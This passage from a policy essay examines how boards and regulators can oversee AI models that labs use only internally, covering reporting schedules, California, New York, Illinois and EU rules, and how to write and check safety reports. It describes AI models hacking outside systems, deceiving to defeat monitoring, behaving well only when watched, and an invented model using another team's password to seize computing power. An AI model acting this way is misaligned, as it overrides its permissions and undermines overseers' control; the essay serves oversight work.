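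Boards also meet too rarely. If a board meets every three months and capability doubles every four months, a lab's best model can improve by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, between meetings. With a two-month doubling time, the factor is about 2.8. A board that meets quarterly might not have met at all during the six weeks that Mythos Preview was in use before its announcement. A board is likely to notice a product launch, which normally comes with plans, a budget and publicity, but internal deployment can begin when an engineer changes a setting.

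People with bad news may also be afraid to deliver it. Sutskever was a director and still used a disappearing email to deliver his. Outside directors are vulnerable too. In October 2023 Toner published an article that, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI. He and Altman discussed asking her to leave the board, and Sutskever at one point supported the idea. He thought the article was close to inappropriate for a director, and a chief executive may well have legitimate complaints about a board member. But a director who depends on the chief executive for facts, and partly for the seat, will find it hard to press awkward questions.

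When the 2023 board acted, it had many complaints but little first-hand evidence, and it had prepared no measure milder than dismissal. Regular reports could have supported smaller steps earlier, such as delaying a feature until the safety committee approved it.

### What labs have built since

OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, weeks after breaking up a team working on AI safety. According to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024), the chief executive, Sam Altman, led the committee. A committee he led could do little to check him. Altman left it in September, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

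The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and it promised them that safety and security would come before financial considerations (Fortune, 2025). Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, but he may attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information that board receives. Delaware's conditions let the committee demand safeguards and even halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.

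The committee has apparently used its authority to delay at least one release. Kolter declined in 2025 to say whether it had ever stopped one, but The New Guard, a newsletter, reports that he testified to the delay in May 2026. No other published account seems to confirm this.

The committee has two weaknesses as an overseer of unreleased models. Its strongest power concerns release, so it may never be able to use that power on a model that OpenAI uses only internally, though it can review how the company develops models. The committee also depends on management for information. OpenAI said in 2024 that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, the committee can demand further reports from those same leaders.

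Anthropic addressed the problem by changing how its directors are chosen. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the directors, and eventually a majority. Anthropic must also notify the trust of actions that could significantly change the company. Investors therefore cannot pick the whole board, though a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

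Appointing independent directors does not by itself keep them informed. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, if a model needed a formal capability report and the chief executive decided to deploy it, the board and the trust had to receive the decision, the report, and feedback from internal and outside experts before deployment. The report and feedback were the most valuable part of this rule, because directors could compare the decision with the evidence and see who had disagreed.

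Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and xAI is now part of SpaceX. The parent companies' directors also oversee an advertising business or a satellite network, so a separate AI committee would help them more than it would help Anthropic's board. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for independent board oversight but is only "morally binding".

### Warnings that stop with executives

In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The story broke during Altman's speech at the company's annual conference (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Some employees had raised concerns about OpenAI's security practices even before the launch of ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security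 Lapses For Years* (2026).

By then, OpenAI's safety committee had not included Altman for two years. The committee could have used its powers, such as asking for safeguards, only if the warnings reached it in time.

The executives' decision may look worse now than it did then. Staff at a large lab raise many concerns, most of which never lead to an accident. Managers have to set some aside, and directors can't read them all. But an executive who has just rejected a warning shouldn't decide whether the board hears about it. A board committee could receive every serious written warning that executives have rejected, along with the executives' reasons, and leave other concerns to management.

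### A workable reporting line

Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's trust settles exactly when directors should hear about a model that only staff can use. The schedule below is one way to set the timing. It depends on events inside the lab, so it works even if the lab never releases the model.

| Event | Deadline | What directors receive |
|---|---|---|
| A new model clearly beats the lab's previous best | Before staff use it for real work | Test results beside the previous model's, its permissions, and tests still to do |
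| A model gains the power to change training code, weights or monitoring systems | Before the change | What it can now do without human approval, and who agreed |
| Someone skips, shortens or overrules a safety review | The same day | The decision and the reviewers' own opinion |
| A model reaches a danger threshold in the lab's policy, or may have | Within three days | The full evaluation, including any dissent |
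| A model exceeds its permissions or attacks an outside system | Within 24 hours | The known facts, with a fuller account later |
| Executives reject a serious written warning | Within a week | The warning itself and the executives' reply |
| Staff keep using an unreleased model | Every 30 days | Its main uses, new problems, and its lead over public models |
| None of these happens | Every quarter | A signed statement to that effect |

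The first deadline need not slow a lab down much. Anthropic could have sent such a notice during its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. That review missed the most worrying behaviour, which is why the schedule also includes a monthly report. The quarterly statement is useful because a board that hears nothing can't tell whether there is nothing to report. An executive who signs a false statement has made a specific misstatement that the board can act on.

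A senior safety officer should send the reports directly to a committee of independent directors. The chief executive should get a copy at the same time and may add comments, but may not edit or delay the report. Only the committee should be able to dismiss the officer or cut the officer's pay. The chief executive will sometimes be right that the officer has exaggerated, and the committee can judge better if it has both views in writing.

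The reports should cover the models' capabilities, incidents and permissions, but not training methods. Directors can read them on a secure system that keeps a permanent copy. Sutskever sent his memo to OpenAI's directors in a disappearing email, which protected it from leaks, but a board also needs to prove later what it knew and when. Executives may write less frankly if they expect permanent records to become court exhibits, as private messages and the memo itself did in Musk's lawsuit. Fixed deadlines help because a missing report is also evidence.

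### How directors can check the reports

Directors should compare the reports with records that the safety officer does not control. The security team can list every model that staff have used and the date each first became available. Any model on the list without a matching notice is a gap in the reporting. Directors can also check records of computing power, because the lab could not easily dismiss an unreported model as a minor experiment if it used a large share of the lab's chips.

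The committee can also pick a few claimed approvals at random and ask the reviewers whether they gave them. If a fraction *p* of many claims is false, a random sample of *n* will include at least one false claim with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a third of the claims were false, checking five would find a false one about 87% of the time. If one in ten were false, five checks would find one only 41% of the time, and ten checks 65%. Small samples will usually expose frequent misreporting but can easily miss a rare false claim, so directors should always check the approvals that matter most, such as those for a model that can alter its successor's training.

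At least one director should use each major unreleased model, with help from a technical adviser who works for the committee. A few hours of use won't reveal every danger, but it would raise questions that a demonstration might not. The committee should also meet the model's testers without their managers present, and hire an outside evaluator when internal accounts conflict. Above all, it should talk to the witnesses named in a complaint before acting on it, which the 2023 board apparently did not do.

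The committee also needs powers short of dismissing the chief executive, such as ordering another test, removing a model's permission to edit training code, or suspending the model's internal use for a fixed period. Without them, a committee that learned of a dangerous model in time could do little except argue with management or dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did in 2023.

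## Working out which reports the law requires

Directors can demand a lab's records, but government officials usually learn about an unreleased model only if a law requires the lab to report on it. As of December 2026, a large developer that uses a model only inside the company clearly must report on it in California and arguably must in the European Union. Similar requirements take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. No US federal statute appears to require a report on such a model.

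### Which companies the state laws cover

The three state laws share most of their definitions. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. The company that trains it is a "frontier developer", and counts as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must report on the risks of internal use. Smaller ones must still report serious incidents, but in California and New York the civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers.

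The revenue test may exempt Safe Superintelligence, the company most likely to keep its models internal, because its revenue is presumably far below $500 million. It could then use a very capable model for years without having to give any state a summary of the risks.

The computing threshold will also cover less over time. If better methods keep cutting the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a lab could use about 0.7 × 10^26 operations next year to match a model that took 2 × 10^26 this year, and the laws would not cover the new model. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

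### California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a report on a model's catastrophic risks when it deploys the model. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Staff use of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 therefore required no public report, but giving the model to outside partners in April apparently did.

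Even if a lab never deploys a model, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models internally. Summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the lab chooses and tells the office about in writing. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

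A large developer must also publish a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. It must cover both internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight, and the security of unreleased weights. The public can therefore read a lab's policy on internal models, but not what the lab found when it applied the policy.

A developer's third duty is to report any "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a spy could copy an unreleased model without triggering a report. A model that breaks into another company's computers, as in the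 2026 Hugging Face hack, may not count either, unless it causes harm on a very large scale or injures someone.

The most likely incident during internal use is that a model "uses deceptive techniques" to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring. This counts as an incident only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The lab itself judges whether it meets these conditions, at least at first.

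Internal-use summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may see reports on internal use. The state may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. That provision does not mention internal-use summaries, so it is unclear whether the state could send an alarming summary to federal officials.

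The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to send a summary or breaking the lab's own framework. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. A developer may be exempt from the law where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. This could matter if a federal agency uses a secret model under a contract that forbids the lab from discussing it.

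### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of SB 53 and applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. The law may not cover a lab that builds and runs a model entirely elsewhere, though it could if staff use the model from a New York office.

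Labs must send summaries of internal-use risks to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, again every three months by default. A lab can use another schedule only if the office agrees, whereas in California the lab sets it. Labs must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened or of learning enough for a "reasonable belief" that it has, whichever comes first. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

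New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. The statement names the company, its main owners and people officials can contact, but not its models. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could ask for a list of models without a new law.

New York's office may send internal-use summaries to other government bodies, a point California left unclear. However, the New York act's confidentiality clause probably contains a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421 from public records requests, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. It seems clear that lawmakers meant to exempt these reports, since the act also requires the office to receive the summaries confidentially, but a lab might reasonably ask the office to confirm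 the exemption before filing.

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the act takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements do not apply until January 2028. The duty to summarise internal-use risks has no separate start date, so it appears to begin in 2027.

The audits could help most with internal models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an independent auditor to check each year whether a large developer has met requirements that include the internal-use summaries. The auditor can see whatever unredacted material is reasonably necessary. To protect its secrets, the lab may require the auditor to read the documents on site and take no notes. The audit covers compliance with the act, so the auditor may confirm that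 a lab filed every summary but not test whether the summaries were right.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act does not mention "internal deployment", so whether it covers an unreleased model depends on how one reads several clauses together. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how companies that sign it can meet those duties.

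Kwon and Casper, drawing on an analysis by Matteo Pistillo, think the act covers most models in real internal use. It applies to AI systems that a company puts into service, including those supplied "for own use". The duties on general-purpose models are harder to apply because they depend on "placing on the market". Under Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, if a developer builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Internal use normally involves connecting a model to tools and company infrastructure, so Kwon and Casper conclude that most internally used models would meet this condition.

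The recital also contains an exception for a developer's own model used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only sorts staff expenses would fit the exception, but one that writes training code for the next commercial release probably would not, because the product depends on its work. Recitals guide how courts read the law but do not create duties, and the exception's boundaries remain untested. A lab that runs a model only in the United States, for staff there, could also argue that it has put nothing into service in the EU.

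The act's research exemption covers only systems that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper give as an example models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study the flaw. They think using a model to speed up commercial model development should not qualify. A separate exclusion covers research, testing and development "prior to" a system's being placed on the market or put into service. That would cover early experiments on a new model, but not months of routine work with it.

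Coverage matters because the Code requires a detailed "Model Report", with test results and descriptions of capabilities, when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper say that, for internal systems, regulators mainly receive only a high-level framework and reports of serious incidents. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the Model Report should be due too. A lab in this position should ask the EU's AI Office for its view in writing and keep the reply.

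The Code is stricter about theft than the state laws are. Its serious incidents include "serious cybersecurity breaches", whether or not anyone is hurt, and signatories must report them even if they never release the model.

The table lists the main duties of a large developer whose model stays inside the company.

| Law | What the lab must provide | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
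| California, in force | Framework that covers internal use | Yearly review; changes within 30 days | The public | The framework, with redactions |
| California, in force | Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
| California, in force | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same office; a suitable authority if urgent | Anonymised yearly report from 2027 |
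| New York, from January 2027 | Disclosure statement | Before developing or operating a frontier model; renewed every 2 years | Department of Financial Services | A list of companies that filed |
| New York, from January 2027 | Framework that covers internal use | Yearly review; changes within 30 days | The public | The framework, with redactions |
| New York, from January 2027 | Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Every 3 months, or a schedule the office accepts | Department of Financial Services | Nothing |
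| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same department; a suitable authority if urgent | Anonymised yearly report from 2028 |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Disclosure statement, internal-use summaries and incidents | Statement yearly; the rest much as in New York | State emergency management agency; incidents also to the attorney general | A list of filers; anonymised yearly report from 2029 |
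| Illinois, from January 2028 | Framework and independent audit | Yearly audit; published within 30 days of receipt | The public, the agency and the attorney general | The framework, an audit summary and a redacted audit report |
| EU, if the act covers the model | High-level framework; arguably a Model Report | Framework updated over time; Model Report when the model counts as on the market | AI Office | Normally nothing in full |
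| EU, if the act covers the model | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Normally nothing |

### Could federal law override the states?

As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a law overriding these state acts, but members of both chambers have drafted one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat). The proposal would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group criticised the proposal as too weak.

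A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws. It would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If that power applies only to releases, it would not cover models that labs use only internally. Whether a federal law would improve oversight of internal models depends largely on whether it replaces the states' internal-use summaries with something at least as informative.

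The state laws could also fail in court. In January 2026, the Justice Department announced a task force to challenge state AI laws, following an executive order the month before. The law firm Alston & Bird suggests that SB 53's disclosure rules may be open to a free-speech challenge because they cover risk assessments and plans that companies have traditionally kept internal. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a lab has to comply unless a court blocks the law or Congress overrides it. Basu reports that the White House accord of September 2026 leaves companies to police themselves, so it would not replace state requirements that were blocked or overridden.

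### Three gaps in the rules

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper examined SB 53, RAISE, the EU rules and a federal bill, and found three weaknesses in how these measures treat internal models.

SB 53 and RAISE require a lab's framework to explain how it reviews risks before it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the length of use, or how much the lab relies on the results. The ambiguity matters less for reporting, because the duty to send summaries refers simply to "internal use". A bigger loophole is that this duty covers "any assessment", so a lab that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise, although it may then be breaking its own framework, which can bring a penalty.

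Checks at fixed moments can miss gradual changes. A lab may assess a system in January, then fine-tune it daily in February and connect it to new tools. Each change can look too small to report, yet by March the system may be far more capable. A lab can also turn one approved model into several versions for different jobs. The EU's Code handles this better in principle, because it requires an update when capabilities change materially, for example when a model gets "access to additional tools". However, the company decides whether a change is material.

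A model's entire period of internal use can fall between two quarterly reports. Mythos Preview was in use for 42 days before Anthropic announced it. A quarter is about 91 days, so a 42-day period that starts at a random point in the reporting cycle has a 46% chance (42/91) of including a filing date, and the state would more often than not first learn of the model from the news.

The power to demand documents is of little use to officials who don't know that an internal model exists. They can learn from New York's registration rule which companies to ask, but not which models those companies are running. Even when officials receive a summary, they get the lab's account without the test data behind it. Employee reports, which SB 53 protects in some cases, may be the only independent source.

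### Proposals to close the gaps

Kwon and Casper suggest that reporting duties could depend on what a model does. A lab would have to report a model once staff rely on it for important work, it can reach sensitive infrastructure, or it runs with reduced safeguards. This test targets the risk well, but officials would depend on the lab to tell them when a model met it. A threshold for the total computing power a model uses in operation would be easier to verify, but would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. A law could require labs to report any model that meets either test.

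The law could also require a new report after particular events, such as a model showing skill at deception, taking on a specified kind of task or gaining access to a high-stakes system. Labs might then train models to score just below the threshold for reporting, and officials would have to keep updating the list of events. Keeping the quarterly report as a minimum would reduce both problems. Charnock and colleagues propose roughly this, with a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change in use.

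To make the reports easier to check, Kwon and Casper propose that labs submit the underlying test data and methods, keep logs that auditors can inspect, or let regulators visit periodically. They also list penalties that would matter more to large companies than a $1 million fine, such as fines scaled to revenue, a ban on releasing models until internal use complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misdescribe internal systems.

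The federal bill in the study, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give officials the deepest access. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025, and it does not appear to have become law. It would set up a Department of Energy programme to test for dangers such as scheming and loss of control. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights "on request".

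But the bill's only strong sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and the bill defines "deploy" as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". A lab that kept its best model to itself could ignore the programme without triggering the ban. Adding a penalty for refusing to take part would fix this. The demand for model weights is harder to defend, because each extra copy is another target for thieves.

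In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026). The state summaries are based on a lab's own assessment of catastrophic risk, so a lab that sees little risk may report little. A duty to describe AI's role in research would apply even if the lab considered the work perfectly safe, so it would be better at detecting the accelerating loop that Stix and colleagues fear. The reports would need to distinguish one model from another, and sensitive figures would need to be kept confidential so that competitors couldn't use the filings to track each other's strategies.

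### Developers' objections

Cost is the broadest complaint. Trade groups including TechNet opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, though some may not have had time to respond to late changes. Kwon and Casper accept that intensive oversight is expensive and that overly broad rules could discourage useful experiments. The objection is weak against the current laws, because the summaries cover assessments that labs should be making anyway and only companies with over $500 million in revenue have to write them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually wary of regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right place to start. The objection would be stronger against continuous logging or frequent inspections, which could take time from the engineers who make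 the models safe.

Leaks from government files are a more serious worry. An exemption from public records laws stops journalists and competitors from requesting a report, but it does not stop a hacker from stealing one. The risk also grows with the number of recipients. If each of three state offices independently had a 5% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 14% (1 − 0.95³). Kwon and Casper reply that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines already handle commercial secrets, but add that this takes secure facilities and expert staff. The state laws limit the damage from a leak by requiring only summaries, which can leave out a lab's training methods entirely. The states could reduce the danger further by sharing one secure filing system.

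Developers also object to filing similar reports several times, though lawyers disagree about how bad this is. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the state laws an emerging patchwork, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes them as essentially a national framework. For internal use, the second description is more accurate, because the three states use the same thresholds, nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same three-month cycle. One well-written summary could therefore probably serve all of them. A lab can also avoid running three incident procedures by meeting the 72-hour deadline everywhere.

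Federal reporting could remove some of the remaining duplication. California and New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of their incident reports, but not in place of internal-use summaries. Illinois would accept a federal regime in place of its whole act if that regime also requires independent audits. Until Congress creates one, the practical remedy is for the states to agree on a common form and filing date.

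## Writing and checking a confidential report on internal use

A common form would help only if labs filled it in properly, and the laws specify little about what it should contain. California's filing page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, repeats the wording of the state's law without listing any required contents. An earlier version of the bill would have made labs publish their assessments of internal models, but lawmakers dropped that requirement, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Lawmakers also exempted false statements that a lab makes reasonably and in good faith. The official who opens a report may therefore be its only outside reader, and will find it hard to penalise a lab for a misleading one.

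### What the report should cover

Delaney and colleagues offer the most detailed guide. They consider two sources of danger: a model that does harm on its own initiative, and an employee or contractor who misuses one. Either could sabotage the lab's research, help cause a catastrophe directly, or copy the model's weights out of the company. For each source, the lab should examine means, motive and opportunity. Serious harm requires all three, so a lab can argue that a model is safe by showing that one is missing. Such an argument, together with its evidence, is called a safety case. Delaney and colleagues want evidence on all three, so that the case still holds if the lab is wrong about one.

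| Source of danger | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Scores on hard research and coding tests; share of the lab's real engineering tasks it can do; ability to hide its reasoning | Behaviour when it appears to be unwatched; cheating on tests; logged misbehaviour | Its permissions; how much of its code goes live without human review; share of known bad acts that monitors catch |
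| An insider | How much more the model helps with weapons or hacking than public models do | Vetting of staff; security violations; number of people flagged | Number of people with each kind of access, including to versions without safeguards; tests of the defences |

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm gets weaker as models improve, and it depends on which test is used. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", an internal model that it did not plan to release. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Model 2 was only about a month's progress ahead of Mythos 5 on a general index of capability. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. An official who saw only the general index would have thought Model 2 was a minor improvement.

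The argument that a model lacks the opportunity to cause harm is strongest when the lab regularly attacks its own defences. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most eventually, because very capable models with wide permissions will have both the means and the opportunity. Motive is also the hardest of the three to measure, since a model may behave well only while it thinks someone is testing it.

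The guide leaves out accidental errors, such as bad code from a model that attempted too hard a task. Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for a similar exclusion, arguing that most of the harm in the events leading up to the Hugging Face hack was incidental. A model that corrupts a training run by accident can do as much damage as one that does so deliberately, so a lab should report serious accidents too. Under the guide, a lab also need only show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of public AI systems, a standard that gets easier to meet as public models become more dangerous. Officials should also ask for the total risk, which Anthropic already estimates in its published reports.

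### When to report, and to whom

Under the guide, a lab first checks whether a system is riskier than anything it has released, for example because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or reasons in a form that people can't read. If the system is riskier and undermines the existing safety case, the lab sends an updated case within 14 days. Other changes, including small ones such as adding a single tool, can wait for the lab's quarterly report.

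Charnock and colleagues also propose that labs report any new use of a model for privileged tasks, even if the labs believe the old safety case covers it. This is sensible, because otherwise the lab alone decides whether its safety case still holds.

One document can serve California, New York and the EU if the lab allows for three differences:

- **Scope.** The state laws cover every model above their computing threshold, so the lab needs a short entry even for those no riskier than its public ones.
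- **Content.** The EU's Code of Practice asks how the model helps to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It also asks why the lab accepts the remaining risk and what security measures protect the model.
- **Definitions.** The state laws define a catastrophe by deaths, injuries and dollars. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the company uses the term in its ordinary sense and leaves legal duties to separate documents. A shared report needs a rating that uses the legal definition.

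Besides the confidential annex on defences against insiders, Delaney and colleagues want a technical annex with test prompts and scoring rules.

### An invented report for one quarter

Northmoor, its models and all its figures are invented. On 9 February 2027, its staff began using N-7, an unreleased model much stronger than anything Northmoor sells. Under the guide, Northmoor had to give officials a full safety case by 23 February, so its report for January to March only has to update that case. Here, an "agent session" is one task that a model carries out using the company's systems.

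| Measure | October–December 2026 | January–March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in internal use | 7, including 1 unreleased | 9, including 2 unreleased |
| Agent sessions | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Changes to training code that a person reviewed before they took effect | 1,188 of 1,200 (99%) | 2,280 of 2,400 (95%) |
| Longest run without human input | 19 hours | 61 hours |
| Share of sessions that the monitor checked | 72% | 70% |
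| Planted sabotage attempts that the monitor caught | 91 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
| Incidents that the monitor found | 6 | 14 |
| Remaining risk of a catastrophe in the next quarter | Very low (below 1 in 10,000) | Low (below 1 in 1,000) |
| Confidence in that rating | High | Moderate |

The share of changes that people reviewed fell by only four percentage points, but the number that nobody reviewed rose from 12 to 120. An official should ask what those changes did. A mistake early in the 61-hour run could also have affected more than two days of work before anyone looked.

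The number of incidents more than doubled, but use of the models grew slightly faster, so the rate fell from 3.0 to 2.8 per 100,000 sessions. However, the monitor got worse. It checked 70% of sessions and caught 83% of the attempts planted in its tests, so it would find about 58% of all incidents (0.70 × 0.83), down from 66%. Dividing the incidents found by those shares gives estimated totals of about 24 this quarter and 9 last quarter. Northmoor therefore probably missed about ten incidents this quarter, up from three. This assumes that real incidents are as easy to spot as planted ones. A model trying to hide would be harder to catch, so ten may be too low.

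The number of models is useful mainly as a check on the rest of the report. If Northmoor reports nine models but describes only eight, it has left one out. Charnock and colleagues considered asking for the number of internal deployments, but gave priority to what the models do and how people oversee them. Those facts are more useful for judging risk, but a count takes the lab almost no work.

Northmoor could describe its oversight of the models like this:

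> Northmoor applies robust, multi-layered oversight to its internal models. Qualified staff review significant code changes, and advanced monitoring runs around the clock. We found no major incidents this quarter and still consider the risk low.

Or it could write this:

> People reviewed 2,280 of 2,400 changes to training code before they took effect. Only an automatic reviewer checked the other 120 beforehand, because agents produced them at weekends faster than staff could read them. We have since read all 120 and found one error, which did not affect a finished model. Our monitor checked 70% of agent sessions and found 14 incidents. In the most serious, N-7 used another team's password to get more computing power, and staff stopped it after 40 minutes. We rate the risk of catastrophe as low, with moderate confidence. The best argument against our rating is that an older model wrote the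 planted attempts we use to test the monitor, and N-7 may be better at hiding what it does.

Both paragraphs describe the same quarter. Northmoor could defend nearly every word of the first, since it decides which changes are "significant" and which incidents are "major". Charnock and colleagues think labs have little reason to mislead officials, because a written report can later be used against them. Their reasoning applies to the second paragraph, but the first contains almost nothing that later evidence could contradict.

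The second paragraph reveals no training methods. The detail about weekends would help a dishonest employee, so Northmoor should leave it out of any public summary. The last sentence follows the guide's advice to present the strongest case against the lab's own conclusion. It also gives the official an obvious request for next quarter, to test the monitor against N-7 itself.

### How to recognise a weak report

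In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR examined an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's best public model. METR judged separately whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly and whether the reasoning was sound. Officials can make the same two judgments about any claim, even without access to the lab.

A report that describes policies instead of results will have many sentences about what the lab requires and few numbers showing what happened. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic listed filters that block help with biological weapons among its protections. In August it disclosed that the filters had not been running on contractors' chats, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported. The gap lasted from May 2025 until April 2026, so the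 filters were still off for those chats when the February report came out. Asking what share of chats had passed through the filters might have exposed the gap.

A report that covers only models already on sale may leave out the lab's most important one. Anthropic's February conclusions about automated research applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Staff began using the stronger Mythos Preview that same month, so by the time METR's review of those conclusions came out in May, the conclusions no longer covered the best model in use. Officials should ask labs to report on the strongest model that any employee used during the reporting period, whatever its name or status.

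The guide lets a lab reaffirm its previous case if little has changed, so some repeated text is fine. Repetition is suspicious if use of the models has grown or the lab has a new one. Software can compare two reports in seconds, and the dates of the tests are worth checking too. If Northmoor's March report still gave the monitor's score as 91 of 100, an official could see that the test predated N-7. A list of changes since the last report makes this easier. Anthropic included one in February, explaining that it had moved its monitors to a newer model.

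Some claims are precise but still impossible to check. To argue that Opus 4.6 could not soon replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its staff. Anthropic said that none of the 16 participants thought it could. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that five of the 16 had at first given answers that implied more risk, and that Anthropic questioned them again before it reported the result. The lowest option in the survey was a chance "below 50%", so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have counted as a no.

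METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, largely because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. An official reading about an unreleased model has no such public record, so the lab's own evidence has to be better than it would need to be for a released model.

A report of no incidents means little unless the lab explains how it looked for them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026 because an outside company's test environment was set up incorrectly. In a letter to the company, the office of US Rep. Casar (2026) noted that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began checking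 its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A report on April to June, filed in early July, could honestly have omitted the April incident, but it would have been more useful if it had added that nobody had yet searched the test records.

### What published reports leave out

Anthropic's published risk reports are franker than a regulator might expect. In February, the company wrote that its automatic monitors checked at least 10% of prompts from most staff who used its coding tool, but did not cover every internal system. It had not tested the monitors end to end, and had made only a modest effort to find out whether staff reliably reported bad behaviour. Its pilot report, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), came with a review by named colleagues and another by METR. Mowshowitz was initially sceptical of the reports, but was surprised by how much bad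 news the August one contained.

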